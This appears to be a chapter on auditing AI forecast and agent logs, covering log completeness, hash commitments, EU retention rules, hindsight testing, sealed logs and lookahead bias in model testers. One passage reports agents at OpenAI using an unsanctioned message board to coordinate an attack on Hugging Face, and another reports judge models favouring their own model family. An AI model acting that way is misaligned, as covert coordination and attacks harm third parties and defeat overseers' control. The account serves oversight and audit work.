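The main transcript may also record only a small part of what happened. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent working on a machine-learning research project delegated 79 tasks to other agents. Those delegations accounted for 89 percent of the run's roughly 13 million tokens, so an archive with only the main agent's output would have lost most of the work.

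Pilditch and colleagues want evaluators to keep their analysis too, including the code, the settings of any AI models that judged the transcripts, the judges' results, and a record of how the runs were selected. Others can then examine the original judgements without rerunning the judge models, which may label the same transcript differently the second time.

### Failed runs

Suppose an AI agent predicts an 80 percent chance of success before each of 100 tasks. It succeeds on 60, gives a wrong answer on 15, and crashes or runs out of time on the other 25. Before archiving the log, someone removes the unfinished runs to tidy it up.

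| | Runs | Expected successes | Actual successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidied log | 75 | 60 | 60 | 80% |
| Full log | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60% |

The agent is perfectly calibrated in the tidied log, but in the full log it has 20 fewer successes than it predicted, a shortfall of five standard deviations. The sceptic from the first section, who bets that the true rate is 70 percent, would turn a dollar into about 15 cents on the tidied log and about 3,670 dollars on the full one.

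Removing failed runs is sometimes right. If a power cut stopped the 25 runs, they are little evidence about the agent, but if the agent kept choosing methods that were too slow, they are the most important entries in the log. A later auditor can decide whether to exclude the runs only if the log still contains them and their error messages. Dubois and colleagues filter out empty and incomplete runs when they prepare a database for analysis, and note that such decisions depend on the purpose. Since nobody can foresee the purpose of a later audit, whoever keeps the log should filter only a working copy and leave the original complete.

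The log must also include the questions that the system declined to answer. A system that skips hard questions may be well calibrated on the rest, and if its refusals are left out, its log will look like that of a system that answered everything.

### Proving that a log has not changed

The auditor in 2026 also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the log since 2023. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. Changing a single character in the file gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. A company that publishes the hash of its log therefore commits itself to the contents without revealing them.

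A single hash works if the auditor eventually receives the whole log. If the company wants to be able to reveal some entries and keep others private, it can use a *Merkle tree*, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle devised in 1979. For a log with four entries, it works like this:

1. The company adds a long random string, called a salt, to each entry and hashes the result. This gives four hashes, h₁ to h₄. Without the salt, an outsider who knew the question could try every forecast from 0 to 100 percent and see which one produced the published hash.
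2. It joins h₁ and h₂ and hashes the pair to get h₁₂, then does the same with h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. It joins h₁₂ and h₃₄ and hashes them to get a single hash, the *root*.
4. It publishes the root somewhere it cannot alter or backdate, such as a newspaper or a public register run by someone else.
5. Years later, to prove that entry 3 was in the log, it gives the auditor entry 3 with its salt, together with h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor computes h₃ from the entry, h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, and the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄. If the result matches the published root, the entry is the original.

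The proof stays short as the log grows because each added level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. A log of 2,000 forecasts needs 11 levels (2¹¹ = 2,048), so the company must supply at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. The same technique can protect a part of the log that the auditor seals before anyone designs a test.

A matching root proves that the entry existed in this form when the company published the root. It does not prove that the entry was true, because a missed deadline recorded as met would still pass the check. It also does not prove that the log was complete, because a root computed from the 75 tidied runs would pass every check. A company could commit to several versions of its log and later open only the one that looks best. A root published in 2026 also cannot show whether the log was edited in 2024.

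The company can make some omissions detectable by numbering every run when it starts and publishing the running total every day. If the total is 100 and the log contains 75 runs, 25 are missing. The company can also publish a root for the list of questions before the system answers any of them, so that auditors can later check whether the log accounts for every question. Even with both measures, someone could run the system several times in private and record only the best attempt.

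### Checking a log against another record

An auditor can estimate how complete a log is if a second record of the same events exists. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an example. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR had both the board's messages and transcripts from individual agents, so it could look in the transcripts for the agents that wrote the messages.

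OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Tracing messages back to their writers showed that this set held only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board and supplied the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set. METR sampled 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind six more.

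If agents outside the collection had written 5 percent of the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain one such message or none only about 4 percent of the time. METR concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. It estimated that the transcripts captured only a little over 90 percent of the activity, because many had pieces missing. The method can't detect agents that left no trace in either record.

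For the 2023 forecaster, the supplier's bills could serve as the second record. If the company paid for 2,600 forecasts and the log holds only 2,000, the difference of 600 needs an explanation.

### How long records last

The European Union's AI Act will require some logging, though hardly for the purpose of retrospective tests. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the database searched. It does not require other providers to keep prompts, sampling settings or eventual outcomes.

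Article 19, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems for public authorities, whose providers and deployers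 must comply by 2 August 2030.

Six months is short for an audit of predictions. A credit-scoring system may estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan over five years, and a log kept for the minimum period would be gone four and a half years before the outcome was known. A regulator could argue that a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" has to be longer in such a case, but the Act gives no figure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough for Article 12 where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or lax oversight. On that view, a log should also record who checked an output and what they did with it.

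AI companies' retention periods vary widely. In 2025, OpenAI kept its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's consumer terms of August 2025 set retention at five years for chats that users allowed it to train on, and 30 days for the rest. A business that runs a forecaster on another company's model has to keep its own copy of the logs, because the supplier may delete its copy within a month.

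If a model's weights are preserved, auditors may still be able to put new questions to it later. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of later models it uses extensively inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment doesn't give outside auditors a right to question those models, and weights alone will not reproduce a system that also depended on hidden instructions, search tools and other software.

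There are also good reasons to delete logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and any archive of these conversations can leak. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires, with some allowance for archives in the public interest, research and statistics. The possibility that someone will later invent a useful test is a weak purpose for keeping people's medical questions.

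The conflict became public in May 2025, when a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

Forecasts about companies and elections contain little personal data, so a developer can usually keep them for decades. For private conversations, one compromise is to keep a random sample and delete the rest. The sample still gives unbiased estimates of rates, but it weakens tests on small groups. If the company had kept a random tenth of its 2023 log, about 20 deadline questions would remain. The expected shortfall among them would be 1.6 events, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.8, so the overconfidence could not be distinguished from chance.

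With a Merkle tree, the company can delete a conversation's text and salt but keep its hash. The remaining entries still match the published root, and an auditor can count the deleted ones but not see what they contained.

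## How a test designed after seeing the data misleads

Even with a complete and unaltered log, an auditor can find fault with a perfect forecaster by trying enough tests or by designing a single test around the outcomes.

### A thousand irrelevant features

Suppose the predictions in a log are perfectly calibrated, and an auditor tests them on 1,000 features unrelated to the outcomes, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If each test has a 5 percent false alarm rate, the auditor should expect about 50 false alarms. A stricter threshold reduces that number, but often not to zero.

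| p-value at or below | Expected number of tests | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.004 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 63% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The right-hand column assumes the tests are independent. In a real log the groups overlap, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. The expected numbers stay the same, but the chance of no alarm goes up.

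The deadline questions had a p-value of 0.004. If the auditor found them by trying 1,000 features, that result is no evidence against the forecaster. Trying just 170 or so would give a 50 percent chance of a p-value that low. Switching to e-values doesn't help. For a group of 200 forecasts at 80 percent, the sceptic's bet reaches 32.4 exactly when 144 or fewer events happen, so about four in 1,000 irrelevant groups of that size would reach it.

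### Naming the misses in hindsight

Like the mayor who complained about the two sunny days, an auditor who picks cases by their outcomes can fault any forecaster who is ever uncertain. A single test of this kind can produce an enormous amount of false evidence. Suppose a forecaster says 80 percent on 100 questions, the true chance is 80 percent every time, and 80 of the events happen. The auditor looks up the 20 that did not, and writes a rule that predicts "no" for exactly those 20 and "yes" for the rest. The rule gives the actual outcomes a probability of 1, while the forecaster gave them 0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰. The likelihood ratio is

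1 / (0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰) = 1.25⁸⁰ × 5²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²¹.

Read as a bet, this turns one dollar into five sextillion dollars against a faultless forecaster.

The forecaster would have failed whatever the outcomes. Even if all 100 events had happened, which was the most likely single sequence, a rule written to fit that sequence would have earned 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion.

Few auditors would present a list of 20 question numbers as a test, but a rule with enough conditions ("shipping questions, except those from March, plus any that mention a minister") can pick out the same 20 questions and look like a hypothesis. The gain from such a rule disappears once the auditor penalizes it for the information needed to single out the misses.

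### One test with many possible versions

An auditor can also go wrong without searching through a list of tests. Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who performs a single analysis can still have a multiple comparisons problem if the details of that analysis depend on the data. Gelman (2014) explains in *questions about too good to be true* that these details include which cases to exclude and which comparisons to make. A researcher can base these choices on the data and still be faithful to the general hypothesis.

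Choosing a test after seeing the data can raise the false alarm rate as much as running many tests and reporting the significant ones. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (Gelman, 2018) discusses a study of political partisanship and maths skills that could have reported an effect in men only, in women only, or a difference between the two. Unlike someone who runs many tests, a researcher who chooses the test this way has only one result, because the other analyses are ones that different data would have prompted.

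Suppose an auditor suspects in advance that "something is wrong with the deadline questions". The auditor can split the logged forecasts by companies and public agencies, and by the first and second half of the year, which makes four groups. In each group, the forecasts could be too high or too low. After looking at all four, the auditor picks the group that looks worst and runs one test at the 5 percent level in the direction of the apparent error. A calibrated forecaster passes only if every group would have passed in both directions, which has a probability of about 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The false alarm rate is therefore about 34 percent instead of 5 percent, even though the auditor can truthfully report running only one test.

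Sometimes a single memorable failure prompts the test. Suppose the auditor reads that a battery factory missed its opening date, after the system had given it an 80 percent chance of opening on time. The log has four such 80 percent forecasts about battery factories, and three of those factories opened late. If the forecaster were calibrated, the probability of three or more misses out of four would be 0.027. But the auditor chose this group because of one of those misses. Excluding it leaves two misses out of three, and the p-value is 0.104.

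Dropping the case that prompted the test fully solves the problem if the auditor knew no other outcomes and the events are independent. If one lithium shortage delayed all three factories, the newspaper story about one also gave the auditor evidence about the other two. A single case matters less in a large group. Dropping one missed deadline from the 200 deadline questions would reduce the e-value from 32.4 to 21.6.

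### White's Reality Check

Investors who test trading rules have a similar problem, because there is only one history of market prices to test them on. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) illustrates this with a newsletter scam. The sender tells half the recipients that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who received the correct prediction. If the sender starts with 10,240 people, after ten weeks ten of them will have received only correct predictions. A researcher who tries thousands of trading rules on the same prices can produce a similar record without meaning to deceive anyone.

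White's method takes the search into account. Let fₖ be the performance of rule k minus that of a benchmark. The null hypothesis is that even the best rule has no real advantage:

max over k of E[fₖ] ≤ 0,

where E[fₖ] is the expected value of fₖ. The test has four steps:

1. Compute each rule's average advantage over the n days of real data, multiply it by √n, and record the largest result.
2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one. The same day can appear more than once. Using blocks instead of single days preserves some of the dependence between neighbouring days.
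3. For every rule, take its average advantage in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. This removes any true advantage and leaves only luck. Multiply by √n and record the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest result beats the one from step 1.

White tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. He took 29 indicators that traders use and built a forecasting model from every combination of three, which made 3,654 models. Over 758 trading days, the best model predicted the market's direction correctly 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was treated as the only model, but 0.204 under the Reality Check.

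A simpler correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.0036 × 3,654 ≈ 13. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this is no evidence at all. Bonferroni's correction is safe, but it does not adjust for how similar the models are. White's method accounts for this similarity by running all the models on the same artificial histories. As he added models, the p-value rose only slowly between new best results, because many forecasts were highly correlated.

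The method works only if it includes every rule that anyone tried. If the researcher leaves out the 3,653 losing rules, the p-value falls from 0.204 back to 0.0036. White shows that researchers can continue one another's search without revealing their models, by passing on only the best result so far in the real history and in each artificial one, along with the settings that generate the artificial histories. But each researcher must include all their failures, and the same would apply to auditors who query one sealed log over many years.

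A published list of trading rules may come from an earlier search, since traders drop rules that stop looking profitable. In *Data snooping, technical trading, rule performance, and the bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998) therefore expanded an earlier study's set of 26 rules to try to cover the full set from which such lists are drawn. They then applied the Reality Check to 100 years of daily Dow Jones index data.

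The null hypothesis for a forecast log gives the probability of each event, so the auditor doesn't need to resample blocks of days. If the events are independent, the auditor can simulate 500 sets of outcomes from the stated probabilities, repeat the whole search on each, and count how often the lowest p-value is 0.004 or less. For the 1,000 independent features above, that would happen in about 98 percent of the simulations.

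An auditor who found the deadline questions by noticing a pattern in the log has no list of tests to repeat. If the auditor is a language model, someone could in principle rerun it on each simulated log, provided it does not remember the real outcomes.

### Choosing the significance level afterwards

With e-values, the bettor can stop at any time, and the auditor can also choose the *significance level* α after seeing the result. This level is the false alarm rate that the auditor announces when rejecting the null hypothesis.

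*Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2025) shows how choosing a significance level after seeing the p-value can mislead. Suppose a researcher claims significance at the 1 percent level if the p-value is 0.01 or less, and otherwise tests at 5 percent. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is 0.01 or less one time in 100, and the researcher then always rejects. The false rejection rate for tests reported at the 1 percent level is therefore 100 percent, or 100 times the stated rate. For the rest it is 4/99, or about 0.81 times the stated 5 percent. Weighting each ratio by how often its level is used gives an average of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.81 ≈ 1.8. If the level were fixed in advance, the ratio would be at most 1.

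E-values keep this average at 1 or below, however the auditor chooses the level. Let α̂ be a level that may depend on the data, and suppose the auditor rejects when the e-value e is at least 1/α̂. Then, if the null hypothesis is true,

expected value of [ 1{e ≥ 1/α̂} / α̂ ] ≤ 1,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the auditor rejects and 0 otherwise. The proof is short. When the auditor rejects, the bracket equals 1/α̂, which is at most e. When the auditor does not reject, the bracket is 0, which is also at most e. So the bracket never exceeds e, and the expected value of e is at most 1.

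If the auditor picked the deadline test without regard to the outcomes, the e-value of 32.4 justifies a rejection at the 5 percent level, or even at 3.1 percent (1/32.4), and the auditor may choose which level to report after seeing the e-value. An ordinary p-value does not allow that choice. Ramdas and Wang hold that even a p-value of 0.0001 does not support a claim at the 5 percent level if the researcher did not fix that level beforehand.

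#### Whether this is the right guarantee

The formula limits a weighted average, in which a false rejection at 1 percent counts as 100 and one at 5 percent counts as 20. If false rejections at 1 percent occur 0.5 percent of the time, they account for half the limit, so false rejections at 5 percent can occur up to 2.5 percent of the time. In *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2026), Chugg, Lardy and colleagues describe this as a move from error probabilities to expected losses, following a theory Peter Grünwald published in 2024.

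Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference*, warn that confidence intervals built this way may not contain the true value at the stated rate over many experiments. They present the approach as a complement to error probabilities and do not argue for one over the other.

A stricter guarantee would require every label to be accurate on its own, so that the rate of false rejections among results labelled "1 percent" is at most 1 percent. Koning's 2025 paper shows that this requirement rules out even clearly cautious choices of level and leaves no useful tests.

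Some researchers use a different guarantee, which requires only that the overall probability of a false rejection is no higher than the average level. *Axioms for validity* (Koning, 2026) gives an example against it. A test falsely rejects at the 10 percent level 20 percent of the time, so it fails. The researcher then relabels every non-rejection as a non-rejection "at the 30 percent level". The average level becomes 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26, which is above 0.20, so the test passes with exactly the same false rejections. If non-rejections are instead labeled "at the 100 percent level", a test can falsely reject "at the 5 percent level" about 51 percent of the time and still pass.

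Koning proves that the weighted average is the only guarantee that meets three conditions:

- It depends only on how often each decision occurs.
- It agrees with ordinary testing when the level is fixed.
- Choosing a level at random among valid tests gives a valid procedure, and choosing among invalid ones gives an invalid procedure.

The proof treats all non-rejections as the same decision, whatever their level, and Koning acknowledges that this is a modelling choice. It seems sensible for audits, because the level of a non-rejection gives no information about the system.

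### Choosing the e-value afterwards

The auditor may choose the level after seeing the data, but not the test. Ramdas and Wang stress that the auditor must use the same e-value at every level and must decide how to compute it before seeing the data. If the auditor instead picks one of several e-values after seeing the outcomes, the bracket in the proof above still never exceeds the chosen e-value, but the last step fails because the expected value of the chosen e-value can be far above 1.

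An AI forecasts an event at 80 percent. A $1 bet on "yes" pays $1.25 if the event happens, and a $1 bet on "no" pays $5 if it does not. If the forecast is right, both bets are fair, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and 0.2 × 5 = 1. An auditor who waits for the outcome and then reports the winning bet's payout gets an expected value of 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 on a $1 stake.

Over 100 such forecasts, the expected value is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. This is the hindsight test that specified the 20 misses, so its result of 5 × 10²¹ was not an e-value and was below the average for a faultless forecaster.

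Chugg, Lardy and colleagues give the example of an analyst who tests several trading rules on past data, picks one with a p-value of 0.00001, and uses that p-value to calculate the rule's expected return. Replacing the p-value with an e-value would solve only part of the problem, because the analyst also chose the rule by its results.

If the auditor had tossed a coin to choose between the two bettors, the expected value would have stayed at 1. The date of the choice does not matter, so an auditor who knows none of the outcomes can still design a valid test in 2026 for a log from 2023. A bettor can even learn from the log by going through it in order and setting each stake before looking at the next outcome. An auditor who has already read the whole log cannot make the test valid by placing the bets in date order.

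## Sealing part of the log before tests are designed

An auditor who wants to read a log for ideas and still run a valid test can leave part of it unread. Test designers may read one part, the *open log*, but not the rest, the *sealed log*, which is used only to run finished tests.

### The procedure

1. Someone who will not design tests divides the log by a written rule.
2. A custodian takes charge of the sealed part.
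3. The designers explore the open part and write a test.
4. They freeze the test by publishing a hash of its code and threshold.
5. The custodian runs the test once on the sealed part.
6. The custodian publishes the result, whatever it is.

In the 2023 log, a random division might put 100 of the 200 deadline questions in each half. The designers see that only 70 of the 100 events in the open half happened, although the forecasts implied 80, so they write the deadline test. They set the alarm at 72 events or fewer, which a calibrated forecaster would trigger 3.4 percent of the time. The custodian counts 74 events in the sealed half, which gives a p-value of 0.087 and does not trigger the alarm. The e-value for all 200 questions is 32.4, the product of 16.7 from the open half and 1.9 from the sealed half. The auditor can report only the 1.9, because the open half suggested the test and its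 16.7 is therefore not valid evidence.

The custodian should gain nothing from either result. The company that ran the forecaster already holds all 2,000 entries, so a seal inside the company works only if its own test designers cannot read the sealed ones. An outside custodian is more convincing. The custodian also has to find out what people already know about the sealed part. The company's 2023 check found that the event happened for 392 of the 500 forecasts at 80 percent. A designer who counts 200 events in an open half of 250 can subtract to get 192 for the sealed half. The designer learns little from this about deadline questions, but a published total for deadline questions would break the seal on them.

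The designer has to freeze everything that could still change the result, including how a deadline question is defined, how disputed outcomes are treated and, if a language model sorts the questions, the model's exact version and prompt. In the example, a designer who could still choose the resolution rule could lower the count from 74 to 72 by reclassifying just two late deliveries as missed deadlines.

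Programs often crash on data their authors have not seen. The designers can first try their program on the open log, and the custodian can try it on the sealed log with made-up outcomes. If the program still fails, the custodian can fix it without telling the designers any results, and publish the change.

The last step matters because if teams leave out the tests that find nothing, readers will mistake chance alarms for discoveries. A published hash shows that a team froze a test, so anyone can ask for the result if the team doesn't report it.

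### How to divide the log

Assigning each forecast to the open or sealed log by coin toss gives two similar halves, so a real pattern in one will probably appear in the other. But forecasts in different halves can depend on the same event. For example, the open log might hold a 70 percent forecast that the governing party will win an election, while the sealed log holds a 30 percent forecast that the opposition leader will become prime minister. A designer reads that the governing party lost and writes a test that bets on opposition leaders. At 30 percent, a fair $1 bet pays $3.33 if it wins. This designer is almost certain to win, so the expected payout is close to $3.33 instead of $1.

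Half the time, a random division puts two forecasts that depend on the same event on different sides. If ten forecasts depend on the same election, they all land on the same side only about once in 500 divisions (2 × 0.5¹⁰).

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same leak in training data, where learning who won an election helps a model answer who won the primaries. It also points out that the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to many questions about 2025 that do not mention it, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments.

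Dividing the log by underlying event prevents most of this. Someone groups the forecasts that depend on the same event, using only the wording of the questions, and tosses a coin to decide whether to seal each group. In agent logs the natural group is the task. Dubois and colleagues ran each of the 40 Cybench challenges ten times. A designer who finds a shortcut in one attempt can guess that it appears in some of the other nine, so the custodian should divide the 40 challenges rather than the 400 transcripts. The sealed forecasts are still not independent of each other. Thirty forecasts about one election may provide little more evidence than one forecast, and the test has to allow for that.

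Splitting the log by date shows whether a fault lasted. The split needs a gap between the open and sealed parts, because forecasts made in August and September may both concern inflation in December. The open part should therefore contain only questions that were settled before the sealed period began. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends similar "embargo windows" between the data used to build a model and the data used to check it. Splitting by date can also hide a real fault. If the supplier replaced an overconfident model in July, a test designed on the first half of the year will find nothing in the second.

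Splitting the log by topic, with business questions open and science questions sealed, is a harder test of whether overconfidence is general. The split doesn't help with the deadline test if nearly all the deadline questions are about business. It also doesn't completely isolate the two parts. Paleka and colleagues note that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects virtually every question about the real world.

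For most forecast logs, the best default is to split the log randomly by event. Splitting by date is better when the auditor mainly wants to know whether a fault persisted.

### How much to seal

If the custodian seals more of the log, the final test has a better chance of detecting a fault. The table assumes independent events, forecasts of 80 percent and a true rate of 72 percent.

| Deadline questions in the sealed log | Alarm if this many or fewer happened | False alarm rate | Chance of detecting the fault |
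|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 3.1% | 31% |
| 100 | 72 | 3.4% | 54% |
| 150 | 111 | 4.5% | 74% |
| 200 | 150 | 4.9% | 85% |

Designers often need much less data than the test does. Reading 50 deadline questions may be enough to suggest that deadlines are worth testing, and leaves 150 for the test. But if the open log is too small, the designers may never notice a pattern that affects one question in a hundred.

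There is no accepted rule for how much of the log to seal. Dubois and colleagues set aside 25 percent of their transcripts for a related purpose, checking a scanner against human labels, and they list the right size for the set-aside portion as an open question.

### Hiding only the outcomes

Designers can often read every question and every forecast without harm, as long as the outcomes stay hidden. Write x for the questions, p for the forecasts and Y for the hidden outcomes. If the forecasts are right, then every e-value the designers could define satisfies

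E[e(x, p, Y) | x, p] ≤ 1.

Since this holds for each possible test, it also holds for one they choose after reading x and p, as long as their choice does not depend on Y. They could read all 2,000 questions, notice that 200 are about announced deadlines, and use all 200 in the test. They would then have an 85 percent chance of detecting the fault, the same as with an undivided log.

Outcomes are difficult to keep hidden. If the system gave a product launch an 80 percent chance in March and 3 percent in May, the designer can guess the outcome. Search results stored with a later forecast may report the outcome of an earlier one. Including a question among those already resolved can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be no. They found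 that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10 percent in another were trivial for the same reason. The custodian should therefore remove resolution dates and drop questions that could have resolved only one way by the time of the audit.

Designers can also look up or remember public outcomes, so this weaker seal suits outcomes that were never public, such as whether a company's internal projects finished on time, and grades that people assign to transcripts. The custodian can keep the human graders' labels from the designers while they read the transcripts and build a scanner. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the scanner's output from the graders as well.

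### AI testers that may know the outcomes

A language model that designs tests may have learned the outcomes in training. Its test might exclude a type of project for a reason that sounds sensible but comes from news reports about which projects finished on time, and the custodian would see nothing wrong with the code. If the model's definition of a deadline question left out ten deadlines that were met, the e-value for the full set would rise from 32.4 to about 123 (32.4 / 0.875¹⁰).

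The published evidence is about models that make forecasts, but memory of later events that improves a forecast would also help a model choose which forecasts to test. According to Paleka and colleagues, stated training cutoffs are unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, normally answered that it had no knowledge of later events. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a November visit. Web search can also reveal later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date acquired that association only in 2021.

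Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026) asked nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the accuracy gap between questions settled before the models' cutoffs and questions settled after them, as measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. Among models trained for reasoning, 98.8 percent of the written traces contained no later information, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others.

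Recent background information, rather than memory of the outcomes, may explain some of that gap. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes. Four still did clearly better on the older of these questions, because a model's training data is more relevant to events soon after its cutoff. A comparison by Li and colleagues has the same ambiguity. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136, better than the 0.204 of GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff. DeepSeek's training data may have included the outcomes or just more recent background information.

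Even a faint memory of the outcome improves a forecast's score. In Zhang and Stadie's model, memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, which reduces the Brier score to (1 − w)² times its value without memory. A forecast of 80 percent made without memory scores 0.64 if the event did not happen. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 40 percent and scores 0.16, which is 75 percent of the improvement that full memory would give. The improvement is greatest for surprising events that the training data covered well, which the logged system is also likely to have got wrong.

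#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to have the tests designed by a model whose training ended before the events. Paleka and colleagues regard a model's release date as a firm limit on what it can know, unless the developer later adds facts to its hidden instructions. They otherwise advise a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. But a model released before 2023 is a poor test designer by the standards of 2026, and Dubois and colleagues advise using the most recent models as scanners because they follow complex instructions better. An auditor could use an older model for simple work that involves public outcomes, such as sorting questions by their wording, and keep the newest model for unpublished transcripts.

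Another remedy is to use outcomes that are not yet available to any model. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests forecasts of economic figures made before their official release. An old log may allow the same approach if it contains long-range forecasts. For example, designers in 2026 can freeze a test for forecasts made in 2023 about 2028, then wait for the outcomes.

Auditors can also check a tester's memory directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared on news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99 percent. It almost never named a direction for dates after its training cutoff. For the deadline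 questions, an auditor could give the tester the organisation and the deadline and ask whether the organisation met it.

Random guessing is too low a baseline for such checks. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2 percent. They measured how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model that could not have seen most of the answers scored 0.64, apparently because it had picked up general expectations about different periods. They therefore used the same questions to compare modern models with models trained only on earlier text. Six of the seven modern models did better than this reference.

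Removing dates from the questions is not a reliable substitute. Every model in *MemTrial* (2026), a study of AI investment agents, could recall asset returns from before its cutoff when given a date. Hiding the dates did not remove the agents' advantage in that period.

#### Judges trained on the transcripts

A model that judges transcripts may have seen them, or others like them, in training. In 2025 Anthropic reported that about 150,000 transcripts from one of its published experiments had entered the training data of Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes treated the experiment's fictional instructions as real. Anthropic concluded that it could not reliably use evaluations related to the experiment on this model. It now marks the transcripts it publishes with canary strings, distinctive markers that let developers filter the files out of training data. The custodian of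 a sealed log could add them too, in case the log leaks.

A judge can also be biased without having seen the transcripts. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models favour models trained on data from the judge or a closely related model. When Anthropic labelled transcripts as written by either Claude or a rival, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were more lenient towards those labelled as Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of ten. Removing names from the transcripts would prevent favouritism based on labels, but avoiding the bias in *Preference Leakage* requires an unrelated judge.

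### Retests of Olympic samples

Anti-doping laboratories have an easier task, because knowing who won a race does not change what is in the urine. They also develop their tests on other samples, such as urine from volunteers who have taken a known dose. They have to validate a method before using it on athletes, so they already know a new test's error rate when they apply it to stored samples.

The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) describes retests of 2,727 stored samples. They led to 73 doping violations, and the International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals. Most of the cases involved steroids, found with a test that did not exist in 2012 and that detects their long-lasting traces. If such a test gave one false positive per 10,000 samples, it would give about 0.3 on average among the 2,727. The programme looked only for substances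 that were already banned in 2012.

The IOC had earlier counted 101 positive findings and 88 sanctions for Beijing 2008 and London 2012 together. It also listed 41 athletes whose suspensions kept them out of the 2016 Games in Rio. In January 2026 the International Testing Agency (ITA, 2026) reported new positives from Rio samples that had tested negative at the Games, and attributed most of them mainly to technical advances.

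Samples were selected based on risk, including the sport, the country and tips from investigations. The 73 violations therefore do not mean that 2.7 percent of the athletes were doping, and they cannot be used to estimate the rate among everyone who competed. The selection does not weaken the case against an individual athlete.

Custody of the samples has also become more independent. The IOC handed its retests to the ITA in 2018, and the ITA will store samples from the 2026 Winter Games in its central facility for up to ten years.

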